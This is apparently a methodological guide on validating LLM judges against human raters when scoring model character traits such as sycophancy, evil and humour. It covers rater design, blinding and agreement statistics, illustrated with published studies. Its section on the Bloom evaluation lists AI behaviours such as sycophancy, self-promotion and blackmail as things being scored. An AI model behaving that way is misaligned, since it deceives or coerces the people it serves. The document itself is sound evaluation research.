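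The range of scores in a sample can greatly change a correlation. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) compared LLM judges with two blinded annotators on pairs of records, some of which matched, meaning they described the same thing. The rank correlation between judges and people was 0.86 to 0.92 across all pairs, but only 0.23 to 0.41 among the matching pairs. People had given all the matching pairs high scores, so there was little difference in rank for the judges to reproduce. The judges' prompts had also revealed which pairs matched, so anchoring may have contributed. A correlation for a trait test is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how widely the scores in their sample varied.

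### Scores or comparisons

Raters can score each answer or choose which of two answers shows more of the trait. Scores are easier to compare with the judge's, and they show whether the judge is too harsh or too lenient. Pairwise choices would not have shown the expert's extra 0.79 points in the air-traffic-control study, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which message in a pair scores higher.

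The disadvantage of scores is that people use scales differently. One rater may give a 60 to a response that another gives a 75, and few people could explain the difference between a 72 and a 75 for sycophancy. A five-point scale with a description of each point is easier to use, as long as the judge uses the same scale or the researchers decide in advance how to convert its scores.

Raters who compare two answers don't have to decide what a score of 60 means, and comparisons suit studies that only test whether steering made a model more flattering. But a comparison can't show whether either answer is flattering enough to matter. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly. 20 answers make 190 pairs and 100 answers make 4,950, so researchers have to choose which pairs to use. If they choose pairs with very different scores, they face the same problem as with extreme answers.

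### Giving raters the rubric or only the trait's name

Raters who have the judge's rubric check how the judge applies it, while raters who have only the word "sycophancy" check the rubric itself.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, ran an experiment on hate speech that shows how much the instructions matter. They divided 60 annotators into three groups and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts:

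| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the definition with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance. The short definition did not increase agreement, and Röttger and colleagues suggest that annotators given so little guidance fall back on their own views. A one-sentence trait description might well have the same result, so raters given one are probably closer to the name-only group than to the rubric group.

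The kappa of 0.78 shows that people can follow the guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines define hate speech correctly. When raters with a rubric disagree, someone has made a mistake or the rubric is unclear, and researchers can try to fix the problem. But raters given only the trait's name may disagree simply because they have different ideas of flattery, and forcing them to agree would hide that difference.

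It is therefore worth using both kinds of rater on the same answers, in separate groups, since nobody can forget a rubric after reading it. The combination of results helps to locate the fault:

| Does the judge agree with raters who have the rubric? | Does it agree with raters who have only the name? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The rubric and judge both work on these answers |
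| Yes | No | The judge follows the rubric, but the rubric describes something else |
| No | Yes | The judge relies on the everyday meaning of the trait and neglects the rubric |
| No | No | The judge is making mistakes, or the rubric is too vague to follow |

A sycophancy rubric based on praise, like the faulty one in the bakery example, would probably produce a "yes" and then a "no". The threshold for saying the judge "agrees" with a group should depend on how closely its members agree with one another, because a judge can hardly match name-only raters who are divided.

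Raters with a rubric can also note which part of it they based each score on, so that researchers can trace a disagreement to a specific line. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators rarely record this. The extra notes take time, and some raters will pick a score first and then find a line to justify it.

### Who should do the rating

The researchers are the easiest raters to recruit and already know the trait description, but they know what result they want and may recognise the steered answers. Colleagues are only slightly more independent. Morabito and colleagues used five volunteers from their own lab, who had not seen any of the data but knew the project's general aims. The six colleagues who rated labels for *Humans Hallucinate Too* were all male student researchers aged 20 to 28. A group like that can check whether a judge follows a clear rubric, but its ratings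 are poor evidence of what people in general mean by "impolite".

Expert raters make sense when scoring requires knowledge most people lack, as in air traffic control. They are expensive and hard to find, so studies often have only one or two. With a single expert, as in Ghazanfari and colleagues' study, nobody can tell whether a disagreement with the judge comes from the judge's error or the expert's peculiarity. It is also unclear who counts as an expert on flattery. A psychologist may be good at applying a detailed rubric but use the word "flattery" differently from other people.

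Researchers can collect many independent opinions by hiring crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online. The quality of their work varies, so it needs checking. Schroeder and colleagues gave each annotator two questions on which earlier annotators had almost all agreed, and the failure rate was 11.6%. Crowdworkers are often better suited to name-only rating, because people on low pay may not apply a long rubric carefully.

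Finding out what the public means by a trait takes far more raters than checking a rubric. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of views takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. They mention a study of toxic language that recruited 641 people but could show them only 15 examples. The annotators' backgrounds matter too. Röttger and colleagues cite other research which found that annotators who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

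Ordinary chatbot users seem the natural raters for a trait that affects them, though the user who asked the question may be the wrong person to rate the answer. Someone who has just been told that her bakery plan is brilliant may well think the praise is honest. Other users have no stake in the exchange, so they are more likely to notice the flattery.

### Training raters and sharing out the work

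Raters who use a rubric should practise on a few answers that won't count towards the results, and discuss the scores they disagree on. Once the actual rating begins, they should work alone, because their scores are no longer independent if they confer. Raters who are given only the trait's name need to learn how the form works, but they shouldn't see examples of "correct" scores, which would teach them the researchers' definition.

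Having everyone rate every answer is expensive, but having each answer rated once gives no measure of how far people agree. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) used a compromise in *iRULER* to check the scores of their tool, which uses a language model to score writing against a rubric and suggest improvements. They hired two English tutors, with five and eight years' experience, and paid each $70.50. After a short orientation session, the tutors worked separately with the same rubric and did not know which kind of feedback had helped to shape each essay.

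The tutors rated 96 essays between them. Both rated the same 24, and each rated another 36 alone, for a total of 120 ratings instead of the 192 needed for both to rate every essay. On the shared essays, their agreement ranged from 0.80 for content to 0.96 for the total score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With only 24 shared essays, the figure for content is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.95.

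The tool's total scores also matched the tutors' well, at 0.88 on a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. But only one tutor scored each of three quarters of the essays, so an individual tutor's mistakes had more influence on those essays than on the shared ones. When Bai and colleagues compared the same scoring method with existing expert scores for 640 other essays, the figure was 0.68. Both the raters and the essays were different, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but agreement evidently doesn't depend on the scoring method alone.

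In a trait test, the shared answers should cover the whole range of scores and appear throughout each rater's list. Raters should not know which answers are shared, or they may rate those more carefully.

### Settling the analysis before anyone starts

Even blind ratings can mislead if researchers decide how to analyse them after seeing the results. They could drop the one rater who disagreed with the judge, or move the cut-off for "sycophantic" from 50 to 60 because the agreement looks better there. Before the first rating, they should write down:

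- how they will draw the sample, and how many answers it needs
- how they will combine several people's scores for one answer
- what they will do with refusals, incoherent answers and careless raters
- which cut-off and which measure of agreement they will use
- what result would lead them to reject the judge or the rubric

Morabito and colleagues ran a pilot with 18 pieces of work to decide how many pieces their raters needed to score, and settled on 54 per task. They also removed unreliable participants from their main study before looking at any outcomes and without knowing each person's condition. Schroeder and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, which made it clear when one failed. They had predicted that model suggestions would make annotators faster, but annotators took 54 seconds per quote unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, partly because they had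 an extra question to answer.

Researchers often use early human ratings to improve the rubric or the judge's prompt. This is sensible, but they then need new answers for the final check, because a judge adjusted to fit one set of ratings will agree with that set.

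## Which agreement statistic answers which question?

Once people have rated a set of answers blind, researchers can compare those ratings with the judge's scores in several ways. A judge can do very well on one measure and badly on another.

| Question | Statistic | Ratings it suits |
|---|---|---|
| How often do the judge and the human give the same verdict? | Agreement rate | Yes-or-no verdicts |
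| How far does their agreement exceed chance? | Cohen's kappa | Yes-or-no verdicts from two raters |
| How far apart are their scores, compared with chance? | Weighted kappa | Ordered scores from two raters |
| How consistent is a whole group of raters? | Krippendorff's alpha | Several raters, with or without missing ratings |
| Do they put the answers in the same order? | Spearman's correlation | Ordered scores with few ties |
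| Does the judge score too high or too low? | Mean signed difference | Numerical scores on the same scale |
| How many cases does the judge catch, and how many answers does it rightly leave alone? | Sensitivity and specificity | Yes-or-no verdicts, with the human's taken as correct |

### Agreement and chance

Suppose a judge and a human each read 200 answers and flag the sycophantic ones:

| | Human flags | Human passes |
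|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 10 | 10 |
| Judge passes | 10 | 170 |

The agreement rate is the number of matching verdicts divided by the number of answers, which here is 180/200, or 90%. The human flagged only 20 of the 200 answers, so a judge that never flagged anything would also reach 90%.

Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement rate, and pe is the rate we would expect if each rater flagged answers at random, at their own actual rate. The judge and the human each flag 10% of the answers. By chance they would both flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them and both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so pe is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which means they beat chance by 8 percentage points out of a possible 18. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, a negative value means worse than chance, and 0 means no better than chance, which is the score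 for the judge that never flags anything.

Now suppose the trait is common. The judge and the human flag the same 90 answers, pass the same 90, and each flags 10 that the other passes. They still agree on 90%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa rises to 0.80.

Published figures vary just as much. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with human annotators on 664 rubric items for mathematical solutions and found 89.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.76. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067 because they labelled almost everything "correct", so chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement.

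### When the trait is rare

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a low kappa when raw agreement is high. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats the low kappa as a side effect of lopsided data, so it omits kappa and reports raw agreement with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) treats the low kappa as real disagreement. Its three model judges answered "no" for nearly every item in one category, and the paper concludes that they did not agree on which items deserved a "yes".

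For rare bad traits, the second reading is safer. With two categories, PABAK is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so it is 0.80 in both examples above, and also 0.80 for the judge in the first example that never flags anything. AC1 is slightly higher for that useless judge (0.89) than for the one that found half of the sycophantic answers (0.88).

A high agreement rate can be just as uninformative in practice. Xie and colleagues also used a judge to check whether generated rubric items were valid, and two of the researchers agreed with it on 92% of a sample of 100. But the judge had passed 98% of all the items, so it probably rejected only about two in the sample. If so, a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the researchers on at least 90% of the sample.

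Kappa has a weakness too, because it changes with the base rate even when the judge's skill stays the same. A judge that catches 90% of sycophantic answers and passes 90% of the rest has a kappa of 0.80 if 50% of the answers are sycophantic, 0.59 if 10% are, and 0.14 if 1% are.

Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem by treating the two kinds of answer separately:

- sensitivity = answers flagged by both / all answers the human flagged
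- specificity = answers passed by both / all answers the human passed

In the first example, sensitivity is 10/20 = 50% and specificity is 170/180 = 94%. In the second, both are 90%. The lower kappa in the first example reflects a real problem, since that judge missed half of the sycophantic answers. The agreement rate hid this because it included 170 easy passes. When the trait is something like encouraging self-harm, researchers most need to know about the answers the judge missed.

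*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends combining the two figures into Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J also shows how well a judge preserves differences between models. The share of answers that a judge flags is

(1 − specificity) + J × true share

so the judge shrinks any true difference between two models by a factor of J. In the first example J is 0.44, and a true gap of 20 percentage points in sycophancy would look like a gap of about 9. Researchers who know the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct for this.

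Both figures rest on the assumption that the human verdict is right. They can also change if the answers become harder to judge, because a judge that catches blatant flattery may miss milder flattery.

### Ordered scores

Plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as the same mistake as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa charges more for larger gaps:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

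Weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the size of the gap between the ratings if the weights are linear, or by the square of the gap if they are quadratic. With quadratic weights, a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point one. Weighted kappa works best on a scale with a few steps, so researchers would first have to group trait scores from 0 to 100 into bands.

Exact agreement can be misleading on such scales. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared automatic judges with human ratings of chatbot replies. Guessing a fixed score without reading the replies matched the human score 60% of the time, while three language models matched it 39% to 55%. But a fixed guess always has a weighted kappa of 0, because it does exactly as well as chance. The three models and a specialised classifier averaged 0.31 with quadratic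 weights, which is poor but shows that their scores partly reflected quality.

Lopsided data also makes weighted kappa misleading. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two sets of ratings of 28 items matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. This would happen if every rating was the same except that one set scored two items a point lower and the other scored four different items a point lower. The negative kappa means the raters agreed less than chance would predict, but a more useful conclusion is that the sample contained too few weak items to test whether they could recognise one. On another measure in the same paper, where the values were well spread out, weighted kappa was 0.85 to 0.91.

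### Several raters and missing ratings

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have both rated everything. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and any pattern of gaps, as long as enough answers have at least two ratings:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement compares ratings of the same answer. Expected disagreement compares ratings drawn from the whole pool, whichever answers they belong to. For numerical scores, disagreement is the squared difference, and there are other versions for categories and for ranks. Here is a small example with one missing rating:

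| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Answer 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Answer 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average squared difference between two ratings of the same answer is 0.67 for the first answer, 1 for the second and 0 for the third. Weighting these by the number of ratings gives (3 × 0.67 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0) / 8 = 0.5. The average squared difference between any two of the eight ratings in the table is 6.86. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.5/6.86 = 0.93.

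Alpha is a good measure of how consistent human raters are with one another, but using it to compare them with a model judge is more questionable. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that alpha treats raters as interchangeable, whereas in this comparison the human ratings are the standard against which the judge is tested. The paper adds that people's mistakes are partly random, while a model tends to repeat its own.

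Their data show that a model can score consistently and still disagree with experts. Three experts and several models scored 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence. Repeated runs of Claude 3 Sonnet agreed closely with one another, with an alpha of 0.83, but alpha between Sonnet and the experts' median score was only 0.24. Mistral Large 2 was slightly less consistent with itself, at 0.78, but agreed much better with the experts, at 0.49.

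### The right order with the wrong scores

Spearman's correlation compares rankings. Each rater's scores are turned into ranks, and if there are no ties:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of answers. If one order is the reverse of the other, rho is −1.

The mean signed difference is the average of the judge's score minus the human's. Suppose a judge always scores 20 points too high:

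| Answer | Human score | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 |
| B | 25 | 45 |
| C | 35 | 55 |
| D | 45 | 65 |
| E | 70 | 90 |

Both columns put the answers in the same order, so Spearman's correlation is 1. But if researchers count every answer above 50 as sycophantic, the human rates one in five answers as sycophantic and the judge rates three in five. The mean signed difference of +20 shows that the judge scores answers 20 points higher than the human on average.

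Whether a constant error in a judge's scores matters depends on how researchers use them. If they only want to know how much steering changed a model's sycophancy, an error of 20 points cancels out when they subtract one average score from the other. It stops cancelling near the top of the scale, because the judge cannot give 110 to an answer that deserves 90. If they want to know how many answers are sycophantic, or whether a model is below some limit, the judge's scores themselves must be accurate.

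A judge can be inaccurate and still have a mean signed difference of zero. If it scores half the answers 20 points too high and the other half 20 points too low, the errors cancel out, so researchers should also report the average size of the errors.

Real automatic judges can score much lower than people do. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, several people rated essays by English learners on five-level scales. The researchers averaged the human ratings and rounded each average to the nearest level, with halves going up. This put 36.3% of the rounded averages in the top two levels. None of the five automatic judges in the main comparison put more than 4.2% of its scores there, so each would give less than an eighth as many high marks as the human ratings. The rounding rule also matters, because nearly half of the human averages fell exactly between two levels. Another judge's mean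 signed difference was −0.46 levels when these averages were rounded up, −0.23 when they were left unrounded, and almost zero when they were rounded down, so it is better not to round.

Elangovan and colleagues found a large gap between two statistics on the same ratings. When a GPT-4-based judge scored summaries for relevance, Spearman's correlation with the experts was 0.53 and alpha was 0.25. A judge that ranks summaries fairly well but uses the scale differently from the experts would produce this pattern. Plotting the scores can show how a judge uses the scale. For coherence, Mistral never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of the summaries.

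Ties also make rank correlations harder to interpret. If 100 answers get whole-number scores from 1 to 5, at least 20 must share a score, and those answers can't be ranked against each other.

### A judge that was good at comparing plans and bad at marking them

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a language model to write research plans. For each of 100 research goals, three machine-learning experts compared a plan from the trained model with one from the original model. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their comparisons. Three model judges made the same choice:

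| Judge | Agreement with the experts' majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 |

GPT-5 and Gemini have almost the same agreement rate but quite different kappas. In a separate automated comparison of the same two models, Gemini chose the trained model's plan 80% of the time and GPT-5 chose it 62% of the time. A judge that always chose the trained model would have agreed with the experts about 70% of the time, so Gemini could get most of its agreement by favouring the trained model. GPT-5's choices are better evidence of which plans the experts liked.

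The experts also said which plan better met the goal's requirements. Claude agreed with them 78% of the time, but its kappa was −0.085. The experts favoured the trained model 77% of the time on this question, so chance agreement was high. A kappa so close to zero from 100 goals is weak evidence of systematic disagreement with the experts, although Goel and colleagues suggest that Claude's negative kappas reflect this.

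The judges did much worse when they marked the plans against rubrics. They agreed with the experts on only 22% to 49% of the rubric items that the experts marked as satisfied, but on 89% to 98% of those marked as violated. These ranges are the judges' sensitivity and specificity, with "satisfied" as the positive verdict.

GPT-5 was the best judge of whole plans but had the lowest agreement on rubric items, about 40%. The published figures imply that the experts passed about 84% of the items in the trained model's plans, whereas GPT-5 passed about 25%. This is partly because the experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it even imperfectly, while the model judges had to fail it if they found any of seven kinds of flaw.

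A judge in a trait test could be good at telling which of two answers is more flattering but still label far more or far fewer answers as flattering than people would.

### How uncertain the figure is

Any agreement figure from a sample would have come out differently with other answers. A 95% confidence interval gives a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For a proportion p from n answers, the simplest formula is:

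p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 90% agreement on 200 answers, the 95% confidence interval is 86% to 94%. The interval for the 50% sensitivity in the first example is wider, 28% to 72%, because sensitivity is calculated from only the 20 answers that the human flagged. A sample of 200 can therefore be large enough to measure agreement but far too small to measure how well a judge catches a rare trait.

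The simple formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. If a judge caught all 20 flagged answers, the interval would run from 100% to 100%, as if no other result were possible. Wilson's interval handles this better:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so its interval is lopsided. The usual method has three steps:

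1. Convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).
2. Add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3).
3. Convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1).

The air traffic control study's correlation of 0.67 on 180 messages has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.74. With only 20 messages, the interval would be 0.32 to 0.86. These intervals are approximate for Spearman's correlation, and they account for sampling error but not for the effect of letting the expert see the judge's scores.

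These formulas assume that the answers are independent, which is often untrue in a trait test. Ten answers to each of twenty questions make 200 answers, but a question that is unusually hard to judge affects ten of them. Researchers can handle this with the bootstrap, which also works for kappa and alpha. They draw twenty questions at random from the original twenty, allowing repeats, take all the answers to those questions, and recalculate the statistic. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Rao and Callison-Burch did this 10,000 times, keeping all the ratings of an essay or conversation together.

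Goel and colleagues also used bootstrap samples to estimate margins of error. GPT-5's agreement was 75.3%, plus or minus 9.4 points, and its kappa was 0.44, plus or minus about 0.20. Gemini's kappa was 0.27, plus or minus 0.23. The two kappa ranges overlap considerably, so GPT-5's lead is uncertain.

### What counts as a good kappa

Researchers often describe kappa with labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977:

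| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Xie and colleagues use the Landis and Koch scale when they call their kappa of 0.76 substantial. But Landis and Koch themselves called the scale's boundaries arbitrary, and other researchers draw them elsewhere. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* takes 0.60 as the minimum for strong agreement, and adds in a footnote that many texts use 0.80 instead.

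The labels also ignore the base rate and the sample size. The kappa for the judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be "substantial", "moderate" or "slight" depending on how common the trait was. GPT-5's kappa of 0.44 is "moderate", but its margin of error runs from "fair" to "substantial".

Whether a judge is good enough depends on its use, so a label can't settle the question. A judge that misses half of all harmful answers is a poor safety check whatever its kappa, but it might still show that one model is far worse than another. If researchers print the four counts for yes-or-no verdicts, as in the first example, readers can work out the agreement rate, kappa, sensitivity and specificity, and see how few flagged answers the result may depend on.

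## How closely have model judges matched people on character traits?

In the simplest comparisons, people have agreed with model judges about character traits roughly nine times out of ten. But researchers mostly showed people answers that the judge had scored very high or very low, where the trait was either obvious or missing. There is much less evidence about how often they agree on less clear cases, such as mild flattery or a half-hearted joke.

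### Choosing between two answers

Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked GPT-4.1-mini by having two people compare pairs of texts. In every pair, the judge had scored one text below 20 for the trait and the other above 70. The table shows how often each person agreed with the judge about which text showed more of the trait:

| Trait | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
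| Sycophancy | 27 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Impoliteness | 28 of 30 | 37 of 38 |
| Humour | 26 of 30 | 79 of 92 |
| All pairs | 109 of 120 (91%) | 173 of 190 (91%) |

Someone who guessed would agree with the judge on half of the pairs. Correcting the 91% agreement for chance, as kappa does, gives (0.91 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.82. That is still a strong result, and it rules out a judge that can't recognise these traits at all.

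The figures for single traits are imprecise. For 28 of 30, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 98%, so the differences between evil, sycophancy and impoliteness are too small to be meaningful. Humour seems to have been harder to judge. The second person agreed with the judge on 86% of the humour pairs and 96% of the others, a gap that chance would rarely produce. One possible reason is that the researchers cut the texts off after 64 tokens, which is often too soon for a punchline. The models had to continue phrases such as "If Alex was asked how a refrigerator keeps things cold".

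A disagreement in this test is serious because it means a person saw more of the trait in a text the judge had scored below 20 than in one it had scored above 70. This happened in about one pair in eleven, so the judge's score is sometimes far from the one a reader would give.

The paper doesn't report who the two people were, whether they knew the judge's scores, what description of the trait they used, or how often they agreed with each other. It also doesn't explain why the second person rated three times as many humour pairs as the first.

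Izawa and colleagues ran a similar test of the same judge with more precautions. Three people, none of them native English speakers, compared ten pairs of texts for each of six traits. One text in each pair had a trait score above 80 and the other scored 10 to 30. Both had coherence scores of at least 80, so raters couldn't pick out the steered text just because it was garbled. For each person, the researchers randomised the order of the pairs and which text appeared on the left. Half of the pairs came from a Qwen model and half from a Llama model.

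They checked the coherence score in the same way, using pairs in which both texts showed the trait strongly but only one was coherent. With three people and ten pairs, each trait has 30 choices:

| Trait | Agreed with the trait score | Agreed with the coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 26 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Hallucination | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Humour | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
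| Passion | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| "Loser" (a defeatist character) | 28 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| All | 167 of 180 (93%) | 165 of 180 (92%) |

Humour was one of the easiest traits to judge here. These models wrote full replies, sometimes with a system prompt to be as funny as possible, so the jokes were probably more obvious than in the fragments about Alex. Together, the two studies don't show that humour is especially hard for a judge.

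The 30 choices also contain less information than choices about 30 different pairs would, because three people judged the same ten pairs. For one person who agreed on nine of the ten pairs, the 95% interval runs from 60% to 98%.

People agreed with every coherence score for passion, humour and sycophancy, and 83% of the time for the other three traits. Izawa and colleagues noticed that incoherent texts often had whole words in capitals and no line breaks, especially for the first three traits. Raters may have picked out these texts by their capitals, without needing to decide whether they made sense.

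The paper calls the raters independent but doesn't say whether they belonged to the research group or had a description of each trait. It is also unclear how they could tell whether an answer was a hallucination, which sometimes requires checking facts. The paper gives no figure for agreement among the raters, but a minimum can be worked out from its counts. The second and third raters differed from the judge on five and six of the 60 trait pairs, respectively. Because each pair had only two options, these two raters must have agreed with each other on at least 49 pairs. The other combinations of raters must have agreed on at least 52.

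### What extreme pairs leave out

Neither study shows whether a judge can tell an answer that deserves a 40 from one that deserves a 60. This affects the persona vectors, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues use an answer to build a vector only if the judge scores it above 50 for both trait and coherence. Their human check included no text with a trait score between 20 and 70, so it did not test the judge on answers near that cut-off.

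Many of the scores in these papers fall in the untested range. Moskvoretskii and colleagues print two examples of early humour that score 39.6 and 38.5. In the first, a woman explains that a freezer contains ice and someone thinks "for sure it was a joke". Readers might find this slightly funny or just confused, and we can't tell which from either human check. Izawa and colleagues print a defeatist answer that scores 53.8, which is too high for the low-scoring side of their pairs and too low for the high-scoring side. Their passion example scores 93.0 without steering and 99.4 with it, and we can't tell from the human check whether people would notice the difference.

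The effects that researchers want to measure are also much smaller than the gaps in the human checks. At the last pretraining checkpoint (the final saved version of the model from its initial training), steering in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' study raised the average trait scores by these amounts:

| Trait | Average rise in score |
|---|---|
| Humour | 5.25 |
| Sycophancy | 16.21 |
| Evil | 16.47 |
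| Impoliteness | 38.09 |

A rough calculation suggests that people could agree with the judge much less often on pairs with such small gaps. Suppose the typical gap in the human check was 70 points, and that agreement falls towards 50% along a normal curve as the gap shrinks. If people agree with the judge 91% of the time at 70 points, they would agree 77% of the time at 38 points, 62% at 16 and 54% at 5. Nobody has tested whether agreement falls this way.

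The extreme pairs are still relevant, though, because an average rise of 16 points could come from large rises in a few answers. In another comparison on the same checkpoint, steering raised the evil score by an average of 11.2 points, with a standard deviation of 26.5. Those figures would fit 15% of the answers rising by 74 points and the rest not changing. If so, most of the effect came from a few blatantly evil answers, the kind of text that people did check. The humour examples, with scores near 39, suggest that humour followed a different pattern.

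The other reason is that systematic errors may not cancel out in an average over 200 answers, as random errors largely do. For example, a judge that adds 15 points for humour whenever a text is cheerful would still put almost every extreme pair in the right order, because 15 points can't close a gap of more than 50. But if steering made texts more cheerful without making them funnier, the judge's humour scores would still rise.

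The humour result is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but this doesn't rule out such an error. The test only shows that the judge's scores rose by more than we would expect from chance. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may systematically prefer certain ways of expressing a trait, and they advise caution about small differences between checkpoints.

They also ran a check that needs no raters. They steered the models with random vectors and vectors calculated after randomly swapping the "trait" and "no trait" labels. These vectors were as strong as the real ones, but they hardly changed the trait scores, and usually lowered them for sycophancy. The real vectors had effects three to ten times larger. The judge therefore doesn't raise its trait scores just because steering has disturbed the text. But there is no reason to expect a random vector to make a text more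 cheerful, so this check wouldn't expose a judge that confuses cheerfulness with humour.

A better human check would keep some extreme pairs and add others with gaps of 10, 20 and 40 points, spread over the whole scale. Researchers could then see how large a gap has to be before people reliably notice it.

### Recognising kinds of evil

Labelling the kind of evil an answer shows is harder than choosing the more evil of two answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a larger model from the same family as their usual judge, look for four kinds of evil that the psychologist Roy Baumeister described. Instrumental evil is harm as a means to an end, sadism is harm for pleasure, idealism is harm justified on moral grounds, and threatened egotism is an attack on someone who has challenged the attacker's self-image.

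They compared these labels with human ones:

| Kind of evil | Both found it | Only the model did | Only the human did | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadism | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Instrumental evil | 9 | 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Idealism | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Threatened egotism | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

The average F1 is 0.82, but it is based on very few cases. The model found both examples of threatened egotism in the human labels, but with only two cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 34% to 100%. Across all four kinds, the model found 21 of the 28 examples in the human labels (75%), including only four of the seven examples of idealism.

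F1 also ignores the answers in which neither the model nor the human found a given kind of evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues don't report how many there were, so readers can't calculate specificity or kappa. They also don't report how many people did the labelling. They consider the labels reliable enough for large-scale analysis, with some caution about idealism. This seems a little generous, because the check had six examples of sadism and one of their findings is that sadism becomes more common early in training.

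### Scoring whole conversations

A judge that scores a conversation has to find the relevant behaviour in a long exchange, which may include technical work. Gupta and colleagues tested this for Bloom with 40 transcripts covering twelve behaviours, including sycophancy, self-promotion and blackmail. After finishing the design of the judge's set-up, they labelled the transcripts themselves on Bloom's ten-point scale, then had other models score them.

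Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% intervals are about 0.75 to 0.92 for Opus and 0.57 to 0.86 for Sonnet, so Sonnet's true correlation could be anywhere from mediocre to very good.

Several features of the test may have helped Opus. Gupta and colleagues refined the prompts by studying the two Claude models' mistakes, and they think this is partly why those models did best. Opus's 0.86 was also the highest of eleven results on the same transcripts, and the highest of many results is usually partly due to luck. The researchers also chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which tends to give a higher correlation than a sample in which most scores are similar.

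Mixing twelve behaviours also left only three or four transcripts per behaviour on average, too few to tell whether Opus is good at scoring any one behaviour. The overall correlation could even be high if Opus scored poorly within each behaviour. Suppose Opus and the researchers both gave low scores to all the blackmail transcripts and high scores to all the self-promotion ones. Their scores would correlate well even if they completely disagreed about which self-promotion transcript was the worst.

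Gupta and colleagues also sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. In a few cases one score was low and the other high, but the researchers examined these and found no systematic error. Some of these transcripts were full of technical jargon, which the human may have misjudged, and others contained borderline behaviour that people could reasonably interpret in different ways.

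The researchers say that agreement at the extremes matters most to them because they usually count how many conversations pass a threshold. Bloom's main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. But this share depends especially on scores near the boundary between medium and high. If the judge gives a 7 where a person would give a 6, the conversation counts as a full case of the behaviour, although the scores hardly differ. A judge could agree closely with people at both ends of the scale and still get this share wrong if a model's conversations often score 6 or 7.

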